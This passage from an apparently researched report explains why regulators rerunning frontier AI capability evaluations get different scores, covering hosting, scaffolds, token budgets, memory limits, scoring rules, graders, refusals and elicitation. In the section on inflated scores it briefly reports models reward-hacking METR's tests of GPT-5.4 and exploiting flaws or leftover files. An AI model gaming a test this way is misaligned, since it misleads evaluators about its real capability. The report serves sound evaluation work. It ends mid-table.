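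Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and then counted them as wrong answers. It does not normally do this for published scores, so a careful tester would see smaller differences. But cut-off answers and a lost reasoning setting can produce low but plausible scores without an error message. The problems were noticeably worse for a newer model, GLM-4.6, than for established ones, and regulators will mostly be testing new models.

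*Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes a similar comparison by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which also found surprising differences between hosts of gpt-oss-120b.

Keeping to one host does not remove all variation in a model's outputs. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) asked eight open models to classify sentences from British party manifestos, 100 times each at temperature zero. When OpenRouter spread the requests over 33 hosts, between 26% and 92% of the sentences got the same label every time, depending on the model. For five of the eight models, most of the variation arose within single hosts. The labels never changed when the researchers ran the models on their own hardware.

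A closed model normally has far fewer hosts, so a regulator testing one avoids much of this. The regulator may still run into the same faults if it accesses the model through a router. Until June 2026, for example, OpenRouter ignored one of the reasoning effort settings on Claude 4.6 and newer models.

### Interfaces that drop the model's reasoning

Two programs can reach the same model on the same servers and still get different scores if they use different interfaces offered by the developer. The largest reported difference comes from MiniMax (2025), whose M2 model alternates between reasoning and using tools. M2 works best if each new request includes its earlier reasoning, but OpenAI's Chat Completions format, which many companies have copied, has no standard way to send that reasoning back.

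On τ²-Bench, which tests agents in conversation with simulated users, M2 scored 87 with its earlier reasoning and 64 without it. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, it scored 44.0 with the reasoning and 31.4 without. The loss was only 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. MiniMax has a commercial reason to stress the difference, since it recommends its own service in the same post, but its explanation is plausible because an agent that no longer has its reasons for the last step must work out its plan again.

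OpenAI has reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer Responses interface, according to Epoch AI. With GPT-6.2, OpenAI requires that interface for any tool use and has changed how it preserves reasoning when someone edits the beginning of a conversation. A regulator that reuses an agent test written for an earlier model could miss this change, because the program might still run while giving the model a different record of its own work.

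### What a record can settle

The table sorts these factors by what it would take to match them, assuming that the regulator uses a service run by someone else.

| What it takes | Factors |
|---|---|
| A sentence, or the text itself | Prompt and system message; temperature and top-p, where users can set them; maximum length; reasoning level; repetition penalty; number format; name of the interface |
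| Code or configuration files | The exact tokens that reach the model; the engine's defaults; the way it adds numbers and breaks ties; how the test program returns earlier reasoning and retries failed requests |
| Control of the servers | Batch size and other users' traffic; type and number of GPUs; software updates; routing between hosts; locked sampling settings |

Some of the code would be easy to describe, but few engineers would think to write "Do not add a start token" unless a start token had already lowered their scores. Even the engine's name is often missing. Pape and colleagues found it in only 36% of 2,257 research papers that used a locally run model and released no code.

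For tests through a commercial service, they recommend recording the host, the exact model name, the date, every setting sent and any fingerprint the service returns to identify its current configuration. They also advise repeating important tests and treating the results as dependent on the date.

A regulator that runs the weights itself can control most of the factors in the last row, and one with a private endpoint can ask the developer to reserve machines for the rerun. It could also ask for software that makes the arithmetic independent of the batch. The regulator's own runs would then be repeatable, which would help if the developer's experts later wanted to check a disputed answer. They wouldn't reproduce the developer's original texts unless the developer had used the same software on equivalent hardware.

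For most reruns, checking for major faults first would be more useful. The regulator could put a few dozen public questions to the model at two reasoning levels, count the empty and cut-off answers, and check that the higher level produces more reasoning. This would take an afternoon, and would have exposed the lost setting on Bedrock and probably the undisclosed length limits.

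## Scaffolds, token budgets and test machines

An agent test also needs a scaffold, a token budget and a test machine. Developers mostly describe these only in outline, so a regulator has to guess the details, and those guesses can change a score much more than the wording of a question does.

### Inside the loop

Suppose a model report describes the scaffold for the login task in one sentence: "The agent had a command line and a file editor and could take up to 100 steps." A programmer working from that sentence would have to make decisions at every stage of the loop.

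The scaffold first assembles the model's instructions, which contain the task, a description of each tool and often general advice, such as to test a repair before submitting it.

The model replies with a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to run a command or open a file. Some models handle one format better than another. *RoadmapBench* (2026), a test of long programming tasks, compared two public scaffolds, OpenHands and Terminus 2. In OpenHands the model takes one action at a time, while in Terminus 2 it has to put several commands into one structured reply. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 7.9 points higher with OpenHands, and Qwen3.6-Plus scored 4.3 points higher with Terminus 2.

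The scaffold then carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation. It usually shortens very long output and stops commands that run too long. The public scaffold mini-SWE-agent, for example, had a 30-second limit in one recent comparison, so agents had to run longer jobs in the background and wait for them.

As the conversation grows, it approaches the limit of the context window, the most text the model can read at once. The scaffold can drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary (compaction). This determines what information the agent still has about its earlier work.

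The loop ends when the agent submits its work or reaches a limit. The table shows what the one-sentence description leaves open.

| Stage | What the programmer still has to decide |
|---|---|
| Instructions | The wording, any general advice, and whether to tell the agent its budget |
| Tool call | The format, and what happens when the model gets it wrong |
| Result | How much output to show, and how long a command may run |
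| Context management | When to shorten the history, what to keep, and whether the model's reasoning survives |
| Stopping | What counts as a step, and whether a reply without a tool call ends the attempt |

### How far a change of scaffold moves the score

Epoch AI found that switching the scaffold changed results on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. It considers the scaffold the biggest single influence on overall performance on the benchmark.

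Gaps are larger when one of the scaffolds is poorly suited to the work. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results from HAL, a public leaderboard for agents, which ran the same models in SWE-Agent, a scaffold made for programming, and in a general-purpose scaffold. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-Agent and 34% with the general-purpose scaffold, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%.

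Leaderboards mix the work of many teams, so they can't show which part of a scaffold affected the scores. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (June 2026), Starace ran a controlled comparison of three scaffolds, testing five models on the same 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Each model attempted every question three times with each scaffold. The first scaffold, ReAct, is a plain loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In the second, the model plays a planner, an actor and a rater that checks progress. In the third, it writes a complete plan and then carries it out.

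On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. Other accounts have repeated the resulting 28-point gap, but it excludes attempts that failed because of a fault in the connection to Anthropic's API, which mostly affected the two more structured scaffolds. If those attempts count as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points. The true effect probably lies between the two figures, since some of the lost attempts would have succeeded.

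The scaffolds' tools also differed, which may explain part of the gap. ReAct had a web browser and no text editor, while the two structured scaffolds both had a search tool and an editor. Comparing the structured scaffolds with each other is therefore cleaner. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.0% on the harder questions when it planned first and 75.2% with the three roles. GPT-5.5's scores on the easier questions with the two scaffolds were within a percentage point of each other.

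Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. On the harder questions, however, the most capable Claude model gained at least as much from a better scaffold as the weaker ones did. But the models ran with their reasoning modes switched off to save money, and a model that already plans at length before acting might gain less from a scaffold that makes it plan.

Scaffolds had much smaller effects in several recent programming tests. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models with three public scaffolds on 642 tasks. Scores for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 hardly changed, and the only significant difference for either was 1.7 points. The third model, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower with one scaffold than with the others. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded and the model explained 2.7%, as most of the variation came from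 the tasks and from chance. If about half of all attempts succeed, these shares correspond to standard deviations of nearly 3 points between scaffolds and about 8 points between models.

A developer's own scaffold does not always get the best score from its model. On the 53 tasks of *SWE-Serve* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.6% with OpenAI's Codex and 75.5% with mini-SWE-agent. Claude Opus 5 scored 69.8% with Anthropic's Claude Code and 75.5% with mini-SWE-agent. Each task was run three times, so these gaps are only three and nine attempts out of 159, and chance may account for much of them.

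The choice of scaffolds in each study helps reconcile these findings. The small effects come from mature public scaffolds used for the kind of work they were designed for. The large ones mostly involve a scaffold that was old, general-purpose or missing a useful tool. A regulator that replaced one good public coding scaffold with another would therefore probably lose only a few points, but one that wrote its own from a one-paragraph description might lose many more, depending partly on its engineers' skill. Most tests of dangerous abilities don't resemble SWE-bench, so the small effects may not carry over to them.

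Reproducing an evaluation that used a public scaffold requires the scaffold's version number as well as its name. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) looked at five cases in which a team had submitted the same scaffold and model to the SWE-bench leaderboard more than once. Scores within a case typically differed by 5.4 points. In the most extreme, a scaffold running Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198 problems, then 277, then 314. The scaffold had probably improved between submissions, though the model may have changed as well, since Anthropic released two versions under that name.

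### One model, 70% or 100%

A recent example of a large scaffold effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, quotes these ARC Prize results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

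The two setups differ mainly in what the model retains. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it writes down. The adapted setup also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction when the conversation gets long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the previous model at every reasoning level.

| Reasoning level | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
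|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The effect of the reasoning level depends on the scaffold, so a single figure for it would be misleading. Changing the level moves the score by 45 points on the standard scaffold but by about three on the adapted one. A regulator that had the right scaffold but the wrong reasoning level would hardly notice its mistake, while one that had both wrong could get a score more than 80 points below the developer's.

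OpenAI had already looked into the cause with its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored only 13.3% on the public games with the official setup. That setup discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Like MiniMax's M2 without its earlier reasoning, the model had to work out its plan again at every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and switching on compaction raised the score to 38.3% and cut the text the model wrote to about a sixth. The post gives no separate score for each change. OpenAI adds that it had previously traced low scores on another public benchmark to discarded reasoning.

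OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores use a standard approach, without company-specific settings, so that comparisons are fair. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result.

The adapted score is usually more relevant to a regulator concerned about dangerous abilities, because the two settings are available to anyone who uses OpenAI's newer interface. But a rerun has to use the developer's setup, or the regulator could mistake a change of setup for a change in the model. ARC Prize lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in the same column, although the first score came from the standard setup and the second from the adapted one.

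### Token and time budgets

An agent with a larger token budget can try more approaches and recover from more mistakes. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) summarizes AISI's tests of the model on simulated cyberattacks and reports that performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, the largest budget AISI tried. A score from such a test therefore depends on the token budget, and the record has to include both.

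AISI states the token budget for some of its headline results. In February 2026 it estimated that the time horizon of leading models in cybersecurity was doubling every 4.7 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that it can complete with a given reliability, here 80%. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI as saying that the estimate assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens. That is one-fortieth of the largest budget in the Mythos tests, so a regulator that left out the limit could get a very different horizon from the same model.

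Even a stated budget can be ambiguous, because an agent rereads its history at every step. Suppose that each of 100 steps adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation. The finished conversation is 200,000 tokens long, but the model has read about 10 million tokens in total. A "one-million-token budget" would be ample if it limited the length of the conversation, but would stop the agent about a third of the way through if it limited the total read. Companies also differ in how they count text that a server reuses through prefix caching. Starace concluded that only the text a model writes could be compared across companies.

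The number of tokens an agent needs also depends on the scaffold. In the tests for *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with the scaffold Pi and 2.6 million with mini-SWE-agent, while its accuracy hardly changed. A regulator that switched scaffolds but kept the developer's token limit could therefore cut off attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment-banking work, found that the choice of scaffold also had a substantial effect on how long agents took, though its effect on quality was fairly modest.

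AISI's latest cyber test shows how a time limit could make two models look very different even though both can do the task. GPT-6 Astra broke into a simulated company network in all 11 of its completed runs, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. If a regulator had repeated the test with a 24-hour limit and got the same running times, GPT-6 Astra would have succeeded in at most 5 of its 11 runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra in at least half of its 12.

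The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI noted that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. But a larger budget doesn't fix every failure. In the programming tests for *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the median failed attempt contained 1.6 to 2.0 times as much output as the median successful one with the same model and scaffold, and the agents that failed had mostly kept working without making progress.

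If the record omits the token budget, a regulator can give the agent a large one and note how many tokens the agent had used when it solved each task. The regulator can then estimate the score at any lower budget and see which budgets are consistent with the developer's result. This works only if the agent isn't told its budget, because an agent that is told may adjust its token use to fit.

### Anthropic's experiment with memory limits

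The machine an agent works on can also change its score, even when two teams follow the same published specification. Anthropic found this when it ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, which recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's scores did not match the official leaderboard, and that as many as 6% of tasks failed because of faults in the containers, the isolated environments the agents worked in.

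The two teams enforced the same resource recommendations differently. Anthropic's system guaranteed each container the recommended resources and shut it down as soon as it used more, while the leaderboard's system let containers exceed the recommendation temporarily. A brief jump in memory use could therefore end an attempt at Anthropic that would have continued on the leaderboard's machines.

Anthropic then ran the whole benchmark with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks under six resource configurations, from strict enforcement of the recommendation to no cap. Three of the six configurations show the pattern.

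| Resources available | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| As recommended, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Up to three times the recommendation | 2.1% | No significant difference (p = 0.40) |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Increasing resources to as much as three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes. The score changed by no more than the noise because most of the agents that crashed had not been on track to reach a correct solution.

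Beyond that point, the extra resources changed the test. Between three times the recommendation and no cap, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4. Even if every attempt saved from a crash had succeeded, fewer crashes would leave more than 2 points of the gain unexplained. Anthropic explains that agents could use methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software libraries or running heavy test programs.

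A task that involves fitting a statistical model shows how this happens. Some AI models begin by installing the standard Python packages for data science. This works with plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the container runs out of memory during installation, before the agent has started writing its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves using only Python's built-in library, which works under either limit. The tight limit therefore rewards economical programming. A regulator whose machines have more memory than the developer's would instead be measuring how well models use whatever is available, which is also reasonable to test but is a different ability.

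Anthropic found an effect in the same direction with its other models, though the size varied. It also ran 227 SWE-bench problems ten times each, giving the agents up to five times the usual memory. Scores rose by only 1.54 points, probably because these problems need less memory. Epoch AI likewise thinks the environment usually matters much less than the scaffold, unless the environment is broken or lets the agent cheat. For a task as light as the login task, a regulator could probably ignore memory limits as long as nothing crashed.

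For heavier tasks, the record should give the resources guaranteed to each container and the limit at which the system shuts it down. Anthropic recommends setting these far enough apart to prevent accidental crashes, but close enough that scores at the two levels don't differ significantly. It also suspects, but has not measured, that scores vary with the time of day, because the API responds more slowly when it is busy and the agent gets less done before its time runs out. A developer can avoid this by reserving hardware for its tests. An outsider can't easily do that, so a regulator using a shared service would do well to spread its runs over several days.

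### The actual state of the environment

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) shows why a description of the intended environment isn't enough. Zero Energy is a cyber range, AISI's term for a simulated set of computers and services for a model to attack. It represents the systems of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. In earlier ranges, AISI had planted a weak route for models to find. The report describes stronger security controls in Zero Energy and no planted route. Both Astra models broke in, but they had to discover their own way through.

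A setup error made the test easier than AISI had intended. Thesis9 reports that the models began with too much access to internal systems. They had no login details, but in effect they started as an attacker with a foothold inside the network. AISI disclosed the error and plans to test starting outside the network and starting with a foothold separately in the next version. Until then, it is hard to say how much the extra access helped.

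If AISI had not noticed, a second team rebuilding Zero Energy from its design documents would have built a harder test, in which the models started outside. If the models had then failed, the team might have blamed its own scaffold or suspected AISI of overstating the result. Neither team could have found the cause by rereading the documents, which described the network AISI meant to build.

Smaller mismatches can be just as hard to see. In the tests for *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, two scaffolds gave agents a different version of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, from the one the grader used. In 13 attempts, an agent rebuilt a component with its own version and the grader then crashed. A list of installed software might include Node but not its version, which would leave the mismatch hidden.

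Nobody can fully restore the environment of a test that allows web searches. Epoch AI points out that agents sometimes find the original dataset online, or sites that have copied parts of a problem, so testers have to keep updating a list of blocked sites. A regulator repeating such a test a year later would need the old list, but the agent would also be searching a different web, which might contain the answers.

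For a closed environment, the developer can save an image (a complete copy of the disk) of each machine just before the agent starts. It can also run a short program at the start of every attempt that lists the files, accounts and network addresses the agent can reach, and save the output. This check could have exposed the extra access in Zero Energy on the first run, if someone had compared the output with the design. It would also show whether anything remained from an earlier attempt, such as the version history that gave Claude an unfair advantage in some of Anthropic's tests. One saved container would be enough for the login task. A simulated company network is harder to preserve, because its state includes what the machines are doing as well as what is on their disks.

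## Scoring rules, attempts and excluded tasks

A regulator could match the developer's model snapshot, prompts, scaffold and machines and still get a different result because it scored the outputs differently.

### How a program reads an answer

A model's score on a multiple-choice test can depend on how the grader handles replies that don't give a letter. In *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, Hasan and Lwowski (2026) examined the official scoring programs of eight benchmarks that include images. One of them, MMAD, tests whether models can spot defects in industrial parts. Asked whether a part was defective, a model replied, "The object is a nail." MMAD's program selects the option spelled most like the reply. In this case it selected "Yes", which happened to be correct. A program that required a letter would have marked the reply wrong.

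Hasan and Lwowski applied both rules to the same 1,670 stored answers from each of five small open models. Pixtral-12B scored 65.6% with the closest spelling and 44.4% when a missing letter counted as wrong. Llama-3.2-11B scored 74.1% and 52.2% under the same two rules. The other three models' scores didn't change, because they gave clean letters.

Both rules were unreliable. Human readers checked 110 of the unclear replies and found that the model had committed to an option in only 23% of them, yet the closest-spelling rule marked 72% as correct. In 17% of cases, the strict rule marked a reply as wrong even though the model had stated the right answer in words.

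Frontier models usually follow the required format, so this problem may hardly affect them. Long reasoning creates another problem because the text may contain several matching letters. For one reasoning model, the score changed by 9.5 points depending on whether the scoring program kept the first matching letter or the last. MMAD's developers had released 13 versions of the program; 11 kept the last letter and two kept the first.

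Hasan and Lwowski recommend reporting how many answers broke the required format and giving the score under at least two rules. The number of format errors alone would not have exposed the 9.5-point difference, since that model always produced a letter. A regulator also needs to know which letter the scoring rule counts as the answer.

### One right answer or several

The format of a question can affect a score more than the program that reads the answer. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test asks models to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. OpenAI had models pick a single answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, which requires the model to identify every correct statement, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%.

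Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier format may have reached their ceiling, so it could no longer distinguish the two models. The question set had also changed slightly, from the 350 described in OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* to the 322 SecureBio now uses, so the format may not explain the whole difference. A regulator can't convert one score into the other, because a model's choice of a single option doesn't show how it would judge each of the others.

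The harder format also needs a rule for answers that are partly right. Suppose each question has five statements and a model judges 80% of statements correctly, with independent errors. It would score 80% if each correct judgment earned credit, but only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, if all five had to be right. In one sentence, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) specifies the multiple-response format, four to ten statements per question and an exact-match rule.

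Human baselines also have to use the same test format as the model. Reed and colleagues point out that the experts' scores on the virology test come from the harder version, whereas Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on the easier one. Comparing the two scores directly overstates the model's performance relative to the experts.

### What an average leaves out

Testers often give a model several attempts at each task. Chen and colleagues introduced pass@k in 2021 to score repeated attempts at coding tasks, according to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026). If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, it has a 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ chance of solving it at least once in k attempts. A benchmark's pass@k is the average of these chances over all its tasks.

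The average success rate on single attempts does not determine pass@k. The three models below all have an average of 20%.

| Chance of success per attempt | Calculation | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% on every task | 1 − 0.8⁵ | 67% |
| 40% on half the tasks, zero on the rest | ½ × (1 − 0.6⁵) | 46% |
| 100% on a fifth of the tasks, zero on the rest | 0.2 × 1 | 20% |

Extra attempts help the first model most because it has some chance on every task. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains that a mean pass rate does not measure how success varies from task to task. If a developer reports only an average pass rate of 20%, a regulator that measures a pass@5 of 46% can't tell whether the two results agree. The regulator could check this if the developer also reported the number of successes on each task.

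Even the name "pass@k" leaves room for different calculations. Testers usually make more than k attempts and then estimate the result for k. If a model succeeds c times in n attempts at a task, the estimator by Chen and colleagues is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose only failures. The formula therefore gives the share of selections that include at least one success.

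OpenAI gave o3 16 attempts at each hacking challenge and reported pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts", but this wording doesn't make clear how it calculated the score. If the model solved a task once in 16 attempts, the estimator gives 75%, because a random selection of 12 attempts would include the success three times in four. Putting the observed rate of 1/16 into the simpler formula gives 54%, though simulations in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) show that this shortcut is biased. If "best set" means the 12 most successful attempts, that one success would make the task count as fully solved.

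All of these calculations assume independent attempts. An agent that can read files left over from an earlier attempt breaks that assumption.

Tests that award partial credit also need a pass mark. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, sets it at 0.75. An agent that scored 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8 on one task would average 0.73 and pass under pass@3, but fail if every attempt had to pass. Moving the mark between 0.70 and 0.80 had little effect on how the benchmark ranked models. A stable ranking is less reassuring for a regulator, because capability thresholds apply to scores, and every model's score could fall without changing the ranking.

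### Google DeepMind's recalculated score

Changing the number of attempts greatly changed a Google DeepMind result on RE-Bench, which tests agents on machine-learning research problems. A score of 1 matches a good human-written solution. According to Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, the company first reported a score of about 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, based on one attempt. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

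The 9 May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives the new score as 0.73 and says that Google recalculated it "using METR’s methodology". It omits the old score, but its text still puts the model at roughly 10–30% of human expert performance on average, which would fit a score near 0.15. Someone who read only this version would therefore get two very different impressions of the model from neighbouring pages. Google still concluded that the model had not reached its capability threshold.

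Counting only the best of several attempts can greatly raise a model's score even if the model itself does not improve. If 15% of attempts scored 1 and the rest scored 0, the average would be 0.15, but the best of eight attempts would average 1 − 0.85⁸, or about 0.73, which is almost five times as high. Eight is only an illustration, and real RE-Bench scores are not all-or-nothing.

Stein-Perlman argues that allowing several attempts better reflects real use, because people can try again or pick the best of several outputs. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded in one of ten tries. It reasoned that a model with a 10% success rate could probably be improved easily.

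This argument is strongest when the user can recognise success. A hacker knows when an attack has worked and can easily discard the failures. Someone with ten laboratory protocols, nine of them wrong, might need months to find the good one. OpenAI applied similar reasoning to SWE-bench Verified. It reported average success on single attempts because the model has no access to the tests that decide whether its program works. A regulator may reasonably prefer a different rule, but it should first calculate the score under the developer's rule.

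### Graders that make mistakes

A second model often grades long written answers. For o3's long-form questions about biological threats, OpenAI used a version of o1-preview from before it added safety mitigations. The company checked how well the grader agreed with a biosecurity expert, then adjusted the rubric (the list of criteria for a good answer) and refined the grader. A regulator would need the final rubric and the same version of the grader, and that version may be as hard to get as the model under test.

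A newer grader may score the same work differently, so it is not a safe substitute. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared graders from two model families. Only the step from the smallest Qwen grader to the next size brought a robust improvement, and successive MiniMax releases brought none. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared older and newer graders on a fixed pool of research proposals. The newer Qwen grader was more lenient, contrary to the common assumption that newer graders are harsher. Upgrading a Mistral grader changed 59% of the selections for the top 30% of proposals.

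The original grader may also become unavailable. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that the researchers lost access to one version during the study. It also found that an upgrade within one model family shifted essay scores by up to 13% of the scale, and that averaging repeated verdicts made scores more stable but no more accurate.

Graders are much steadier when they only decide whether an answer is right or wrong. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.8% across three grading prompts. The share of errors that favoured the answer varied from 52% to 81%, but errors were so rare that this variation would move a benchmark score by only about two points. On ambiguous answers, accuracy fell to 62–66%.

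A regulator could therefore probably use a different competent grader for short factual answers. It should be more careful with tests such as SecureBio's World Class Bio, in which a rubric lists what a free-form answer must and must not contain. STREAM asks developers to name the grading model and state whether they compared it with other graders. A sample of graded answers would be more useful, because the regulator could run its own grader on them and measure any difference in grading before starting the rerun.

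A scoring program can give the same wrong verdict every time it runs. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently. OpenAI found that the tests for at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) rejected working solutions. A regulator that wrote better tests would get a higher score from the same outputs.

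### Refusals and failed attempts

GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, 86% or 90% on the same 60 biology questions, depending on how the tester counted refusals. These figures assume that each answer is either a refusal or an attempt, but some are both. In April 2026 SecureBio tested two versions of GPT-5.5 before release and found that the model sometimes declined to help but then completed part or all of the task. When SecureBio asked it to plan a protein-design project, every run contained a refusal, yet the average score was above zero.

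When a model refuses but still earns points in a run, SecureBio's raw score keeps those points, and its refusal-corrected score leaves the run out. A third option is to score every refusal as zero. In a test of dangerous abilities, the raw points are informative because the user receives the help even if the model also refuses.

A score that excludes refusals is unreliable when few answers remain. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of SecureBio's questions on human pathogens and outscored the newer GPT-5.5 version on the rest, which may have been easier.

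The scoring rule must also cover attempts that produce nothing. In its older SWE-bench setup, OpenAI gave models five attempts at each problem and averaged only over those that produced a change to the program. If four attempts produced nothing and the fifth worked, the problem counted as 100% solved, although the model had succeeded in only 20% of its attempts. For o3, OpenAI used a different scaffold and averaged over four attempts, and it said that errors no longer had much effect on the results. A comparison of o3 with models from before o3-mini therefore mixes two scoring rules and two scaffolds.

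It makes sense to repeat an attempt that failed because of a network fault and to count one that failed because the agent gave up. An attempt that failed because its container ran out of memory is harder to classify, since both the machine and the agent's choice of method contribute. Whichever rule the developer chose, the record should give the number of attempts it affected.

### Tasks that drop out

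OpenAI ran o3 on the 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks that it had validated on its own infrastructure. Epoch AI attributes the missing 23 to infrastructure problems. The helpful-only version of o3 scored 71% on the 477. Its score on all 500 would have been about 68% if it had failed every missing task, and about 72% if it had solved them all. The exclusion matters little for a broad comparison, but it could matter if the score is near a threshold. To repeat the test, a regulator would need to know which tasks were excluded as well as how many.

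Google left out two tasks from RE-Bench and five hacking challenges from another test because they required internet access, which it disallowed for security reasons. The reason is sensible, but excluding tasks still changes the score. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 75 of the remaining 76 hacking challenges, or 99%. Counting the five excluded challenges as failures would lower its score to 93%.

Exclusions deserve more suspicion when the developer makes them after seeing the results. Removing a broken task is legitimate at any time, but testers are more likely to look for faults in tasks with surprising results. A dated list of exclusions, with reasons, would let a regulator see which tasks the developer removed after the first run and calculate the score with and without them.

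### The shortest sufficient specification

If a regulator already has the outputs and the answer key, very little text is needed to fix the score. For a multiple-response test like the virology one, with ten attempts at each question, the following would do:

The score covers all 322 questions and all ten stored attempts at each; none are excluded. An attempt is correct only if the set of letters after its last "Answer:" matches the key exactly. Refusals, crashes, and missing, unreadable or cut-off answers count as wrong. The final score is the unweighted mean of each question's share of correct attempts.

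To report pass@5 instead, the developer would replace the last sentence with the estimator by Chen and colleagues, setting n = 10 and k = 5. It would also list any excluded questions. For the login task, it would have to supply the grading programs as files. Where a second model judges the answers, the developer would also have to supply the stored verdicts, since the same grader with the same rubric may produce a different verdict the next time.

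## Whether a less skilled outside team would understate capability

A regulator with the right model snapshot and a record that specifies the prompts, budget and scoring may still get a lower score than the developer because its engineers are worse at getting the model to do the task. The regulator could then accuse the developer of exaggerating or, worse, conclude that a dangerous model is harmless.

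The argument for expecting a lower score has three premises:

1. A score is at most what the model can do under the rules of the test.
2. Getting a model to reach that level takes effort and skill.
3. Outside teams have less of both than the developer.

If all this is true, outside teams will tend to score below the developer, as long as the developer's extra effort still raises the score. If a week's work is enough to reach the model's limit, spending three months won't raise the score any further.

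### How a score can exceed the model's ability

A model can get credit for a task it can't do. The grader may accept a wrong answer, the solution may be on the internet, or a stray hint in the prompt may reveal it. The model may also exploit a flaw in the test, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example from METR's tests of GPT-5.4. The first estimate of the model's time horizon was about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of the successes were reward hacks, and excluding them lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. A team that skipped the review would have reported roughly double the corrected figure.

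Elicitation can also inflate a score. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* warns that testers overestimate a model if they improve their prompts and tools on the same tasks they use for the final score. Some improvements will work only on those tasks.

A less skilled team can therefore produce a score that is too low or too high. On long agent tasks, too low is probably more common, because one fault at any step can end an attempt, while a false success requires a weakness in the grader or the environment. But a regulator can't treat its own score as a safe minimum until someone has read the successful attempts.

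### Elicitation as a procedure

METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines describe a cycle of testing and repair. METR called them "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" because it had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way.

Testers split the tasks into a development set for experimenting and a test set reserved for the final score. They give the model the best scaffold and tools they have and, if necessary, train it to follow instructions and use the tools. They then run it on the development tasks, read the failed attempts, and sort them into three types, all of which could occur in the login task.

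| Type of failure | Meaning | Example from the login task | What testers do |
|---|---|---|---|
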